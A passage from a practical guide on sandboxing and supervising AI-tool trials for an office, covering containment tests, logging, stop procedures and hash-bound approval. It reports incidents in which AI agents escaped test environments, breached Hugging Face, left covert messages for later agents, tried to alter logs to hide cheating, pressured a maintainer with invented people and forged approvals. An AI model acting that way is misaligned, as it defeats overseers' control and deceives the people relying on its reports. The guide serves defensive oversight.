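| Nono | Isolation by the operating system's kernel | On Linux, it couldn't protect a single file inside a permitted folder. Limiting the network took careful configuration |
| OMAC (TNG's own) | The password file, reading and writing outside the project, network traffic through a controlled proxy | TNG names no specific failure |
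| Container-based sandbox (TNG's own) | The network, the host computer's files, the password file | The agent deleted the container's entire file system |

TNG's own products did best in its tests, which is a reason for some caution, and TNG doesn't report in the post how often it repeated each test. OMAC also prompts the user to approve access as the need arises, so its results depend partly on what the user chose to permit. An office with less patient staff might get worse results.

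The result for Claude Code conflicts with Anthropic's description of a sandbox that has no network access by default. TNG used the mode that skips permission prompts. This or another setting may explain the difference, but the post doesn't include the settings or the version number. The two accounts therefore don't show how Claude Code will behave on a reader's own machine, but a single connection attempt on that machine would.

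The right choice also depends on what the sandbox is for. The container that lost all its files would still have kept an unreviewed newsletter from the public, which is what matters in a trial that holds output for review. A team that wanted to protect a week's work inside the container would consider the same loss a serious failure. TNG recommends using even an imperfect sandbox, and notes that its findings apply only to the versions it tested.

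### What makes a passed test expire

A passed test describes the environment on the day of the test. Several kinds of change can make it out of date:

- A new model. The website will still refuse the same request from the same account, so the direct tests should give the same results. But a more capable model may find a route that isn't on the list, as OpenAI's did in the NanoGPT test described earlier. The office should go through its list of routes again, and an evaluator should repeat the supervised escape attempts.
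- A new connector, or a new action in an old one. This adds a route that nobody has tested.
- A new token. It may have a wider scope or belong to a different account. The tester should repeat the permitted and the forbidden action with the new token, and confirm that the old one no longer works.
- A changed setting or a software update. GitLab's developers once widened the sandbox's write access from a single subfolder of `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, to all of it, as GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* records. They had a good reason, since models naturally put temporary files there. But anyone who had tested the old limit now had a result for a sandbox that no longer existed.
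- A new domain registration. An invented company name that was free in spring may belong to a real business by summer, without any change inside the environment. Irregular now says that it needs to check its invented names again before each run, because people constantly register new domains. An office can avoid the problem by using the reserved names described earlier or a domain that it owns.

An incident also invalidates earlier test results, even if nobody has changed anything yet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

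Many of these changes happen without notice to the people running the trial. Before each session, the tester can compare the current versions with those recorded in the sixth step and repeat the affected tests if anything differs. For the communications office, it is probably easier to repeat all the quick tests at the start of every session and run the slower test, which involves waiting for the workflow rule, only once a week.

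## Monitoring the trial and opening routes after review

Once the boundary has passed its tests and the trial begins, the staff need records that would reveal a route nobody tested, and a rehearsed way to stop the tool if they find one. After the review, they need a way to release only the approved content.

### What to record while output is held

Four kinds of record are worth keeping:

- Tool calls: the time, the session, the action requested with its full details, the result, and who or what allowed it.
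- Network attempts: the destination, the account used, the amount of data, and whether the firewall or proxy let the connection through.
- Changes at the destination: new posts, drafts, scheduled items, messages and files, taken from the receiving service's own log.
- The set-up: the versions of the tool and model, the settings, the scope of each token and any standing instructions.

Staff can match each change at a destination to a tool call or a colleague's action. A change that matches neither probably came by a route missing from the inventory. If a tool call reports success but the expected change never appears, the content may have gone to the wrong account.

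A record of the set-up matters when someone discovers a mistake late. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on this summer's incidents, describes a hypothetical evaluator that discovers after three months that it configured a test wrongly. To tell customers whether the fault affected their runs, the evaluator would need to know which version ran, under which configuration, who approved it and what had changed. A charity that learns in January that its chat app had too wide a scope for one week in November would need the same information.

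The tool must not be able to change or delete these records. When OpenAI reviewed its July incident, it found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. For an office, a website's activity log is usually safe enough if the trial account isn't an administrator on that site. Other logs can go to an account the tool can't log in to. Logs often contain the held text, so an automatic alert that quotes a draft to a wide mailing list would release it.

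An office can detect trouble more easily than a security tester can. Irregular explains that logs of cybersecurity tests are full of suspicious activity because the models are supposed to attack things, and that existing monitoring tools flag most of the permitted attacks too. In a trial that holds output for review, the tool should release nothing, so even one release warrants an alert. Staff should also get an alert if the boundary blocks an attempt that wasn't one of their own tests, if a canary appears outside it, or if a log stops receiving entries.

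### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reached the internet through the shared package service described earlier.

OpenAI had received a warning two weeks before, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to the cybersecurity evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator rights in the package service the day before.

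Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable. This time the responders found the unauthorised access, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the paths the agents had exploited, and launched a rebuilt service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the agents' message board was.

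Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, since the agents could have found the second flaw whenever the evaluations resumed. But it could have let responders find the administrator access about a week earlier, with no agents running. OpenAI says some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams who receive a page can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed evidence that the run was harmless to let it continue, whereas they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody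 responds. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate in hindsight.

An office can easily adopt the same rule, because pausing a newsletter trial for an afternoon causes little disruption. Anyone who dismisses an alert should write down why. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

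### Blocking an action before it runs

Even with a 30-minute rule, an agent has time to send a newsletter. In August, Anthropic reported building a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, that can act sooner. It detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

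Ending the task gives a persistent agent fewer chances to get around a block than Claude Code's auto mode, which lets it keep trying. The classifier can still miss an attempt, so it doesn't replace a technical limit. An office can get much the same effect by having the website refuse the assistant's request to publish, then stopping the session and not resuming it until somebody has read the log.

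### The stop procedure

1. Halt the runs. Do this from outside the model by closing the program, shutting down the virtual machine or ending the session in the vendor's console. Closing a laptop doesn't stop a session that runs in the cloud. Pause any scheduled task or workflow that could start the tool again.
2. Revoke the tokens on the receiving services' own pages, and confirm that a request with each old token fails.
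3. Empty the queues. Using a staff login, cancel scheduled posts, unsent newsletters and waiting workflow runs.
4. Check the destinations. Look for unexpected content while logged out, then look in the settings for new accounts, tokens, share links and automations.

The order matters because a running agent, or another session with a valid token, can refill a queue while a colleague is emptying it. Cancelling the queue still has to follow quickly, because items already in it can go out without the token. If a newsletter is due out within minutes, a second person should pause the mailing service while the first halts the runs. Before deleting anything, they should save a copy of it and the logs.

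The fourth step includes checking for anything a later session could use. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A trial should therefore restart from a clean copy with new tokens.

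The office can rehearse the stopping procedure with a harmless scheduled post and record how long it takes. It might find, for example, that stopping takes 40 minutes because only one person knows the mailing service's password.

### Trials that need live access

Some trials seem to need a real internet connection. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic cybersecurity test. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it could underestimate what a model would let them do after release. Irregular has a commercial interest in running such tests, but the argument is sound. An office testing an AI research assistant has a milder version of the same problem, because a trial that uses only saved web pages can't show how the assistant handles pages that have changed or disappeared.

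The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access for this reason. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

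In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, and nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs is about one in five. These rates don't carry over to ordinary products, which keep their filters on. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the task appear solvable only by going outside the agent's scope.

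The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the 28th, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own. After the alert, staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, but downloading tools doesn't require creating accounts or writing to strangers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain what they could use the internet for. OpenAI also says the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions weren't necessary for the task. Irregular's argument therefore justifies access to specific online resources, but not an open connection. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment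 process. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that laboratories and security firms are reconsidering how they test advanced models.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* sets out a compromise in three stages. Tests begin on simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval. For an office, limited access would require:

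- A written reason why a stand-in or a saved copy won't do.
- A short list of destinations, with read-only access where possible and a separate account for anything else.
- Instructions that state what the tool may and may not do there.
- Monitoring that somebody watches during the session and that can end it. Anthropic treats this as the deciding question when an outside evaluator wants internet access for an unreleased model.
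- The agreement of anyone who will receive the output, and a time at which access ends.

The instructions are worth writing even though they enforce nothing. Rashidi (2026) cites an experiment on agents that do more than the user asked in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

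### Binding approval to the content

Before content leaves the trial, someone has to make sure that the released version is the one the reviewer approved. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing even one comma in the file gives a completely different result. If d is the approved content, d′ is the content about to go out and H is the hash function, the rule is:

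Release d′ only if H(d′) = H(d).

Suppose the charity's manager approves a spring fair newsletter that says "Entry costs £5, or nothing for under-16s." A colleague then asks the assistant to shorten it.

| Time | Event | Fingerprint | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | The manager reads the draft and approves it | A | Valid for A |
| 14:25 | The assistant shortens the sentence to "Entry is free" | B | Cancelled |
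| 15:00 | The release program compares B with A and refuses to send | B | None |
| 15:10 | The manager restores the price, reads the whole draft again and approves it | C | Valid for C |
| 15:12 | The program sends the stored copy | C | Used |

If the approval had applied to "the spring newsletter" instead of to a fingerprint, the 14:25 version would have gone out with a valid approval and an unreviewed false statement.

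The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects what readers receive, including the subject line, the recipient list, the attachments and the addresses behind the links. Images should be part of the stored message, because the fingerprint covers only the address of a remote image and someone can replace the picture there. Mailing services may also rewrite links or formatting, so the reviewer should approve the version that includes those changes.

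The program also has to send the same copy it checked. If it checks a shared file and the mailing service then fetches that file again, the assistant could change it in between. Rashidi lists the broader fault, "authorization is checked once and trusted forever", among four root causes of the problems that security researchers study in coding agents. In one experiment in the survey, a combination of defences reduced the share of agent runs with such gaps only from 12% to 8%. Comparing fingerprints on a locked copy is simpler and doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

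The record of approval must also be out of the agent's reach. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent left a fake message telling the next agent that its code change was approved and only needed merging. It also used a second account to praise the code as an independent reviewer. A chat message reading "approved" is therefore poor evidence. Reviewers should approve changes through a login that the agent doesn't have, and the fingerprint should be stored where only reviewers can write.

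An office without a programmer can save the approved file in a folder the assistant can't open, and have a colleague publish it from there by hand. `Get-FileHash` in Windows PowerShell, or `shasum -a 256` on a Mac, shows a file's fingerprint. For code in a Git repository, the reviewer can approve a particular commit identifier, which Git calculates from the files and their history.

### What "behaviour verified" can mean

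Before opening a route, staff may want to record that they have verified the tool's behaviour. The claims they can reasonably make depend on the grade of containment.

For a drafting-only tool, "verified" can mean that the account had no working connectors or share links on the test date, and that a person read each text before release, however accurate the earlier drafts were.

For generated code, a successful trial can mean that one exact version, identified by its fingerprint, ran in the sandbox on stated inputs and made only the expected file changes and network attempts. Other inputs may trigger parts of the program that never ran. For example, a script that emails a report only on the last day of the month would send nothing during a trial on the 12th. If the tool generates the script again, the new version needs its own test.

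Staff can verify that the boundary blocked an autonomous agent's forbidden attempts, and can report how many runs stayed within scope under a given set-up. They can't infer from this how the agent will act elsewhere. In a test that OpenAI built after the July incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An agent that stays within scope under one set of instructions may therefore not do so under another.

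### Opening routes one at a time

Opening a route should let approved content through. The tool doesn't need permission to publish, because a colleague or a separate release program can publish the content. If the tool must have a token, the token should expire after the task, since one left active by mistake would let the tool release later content too.

The staff should open one route at a time so that they can trace any problem to its source. They should start with the smallest audience and with routes where they can withdraw the content. Each step needs a criterion, a date and a person responsible for checking it. The Record quotes a critic who found these missing from Irregular's account of its improvements and complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". AISI did better by naming three changes it would make before resuming its riskiest tests. *Building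 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all three and could resume most of its evaluations.

The communications office could use this schedule after its month of review, adding the newsletter as a final step:

| Route | Opens | Audience | Can staff take it back? | Criterion for the next step | Re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
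| Chat channel | 7 December | Staff and two agency guests | Mostly | Every message matches an approved fingerprint, and the release program refuses an altered test message | 14 December |
| Events site | 14 December | Visitors to a small site | Partly | As above, and staff have restored an earlier page within ten minutes | 11 January |
| Main website | 11 January | Anyone on the web | Partly | As above, and no page has needed a factual correction | 1 February |
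| Newsletter | 1 February | All subscribers | No | No next step. The route stays open only if every issue matches its approved fingerprint | 1 March |

The volunteer's workflow rule stays off throughout, because it can't check for approval.

The criteria test the release process more than the quality of the writing. Even after 20 messages without a fault, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the calculation given earlier, so the reviewers should go on reading everything. On each re-check date, the person responsible repeats the negative tests and compares the released content with the approvals. If the criterion isn't met, the route closes again and the later ones stay closed. Where a service allows it, the release program's token should expire on the re-check date, so that the route closes automatically if everyone forgets the re-check.
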